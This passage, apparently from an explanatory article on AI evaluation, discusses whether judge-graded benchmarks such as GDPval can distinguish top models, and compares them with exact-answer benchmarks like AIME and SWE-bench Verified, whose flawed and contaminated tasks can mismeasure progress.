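By contrast, the leading score on GDP.pdf, a judge-graded test of professional work, was only about a third in September. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which also uses judges to grade professional work, the top three models, from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot, have Elo ratings of 1866, 1857 and 1856, with margins of error of about 26 points. These models may be equally good at office work, or the judges may be unable to tell them apart.

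Tasks in mathematics and professional work differ too much for us to conclude that judges are hiding progress in professional work as fast as the progress in mathematics. Mahmoud and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has been highly effective in mathematics and coding because a program can check the results during training as well as in the final test. Models may therefore have improved faster in those fields.

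Exact-answer and proof benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so comparing them would mix the effect of the grading with the difficulty of the problems. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models solved more than 95 per cent of all but the hardest problems on the AIME, a school competition with short numerical answers. No model had solved either of that year's two hardest olympiad problems.

Benchmarks that don't use judges can also mismeasure progress. According to AI Evaluation Digest, OpenAI no longer considers SWE-bench Verified a reliable measure of leading models' coding ability, because many tasks are flawed and models are increasingly likely to have seen them in training. Progress can look smaller than it is when tasks are flawed, and larger when models have already seen them.

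The clearest way to measure a judge's effect on a trend is to grade the same work from successive models with and without the judge, as Li did for code. FrontierCode 2.0 already uses both tests and a judge with a rubric. If its operators published the two results separately for each model, readers could see whether the judge's scores rose faster or slower than the test results, though the rubric also covers qualities that tests can't measure.
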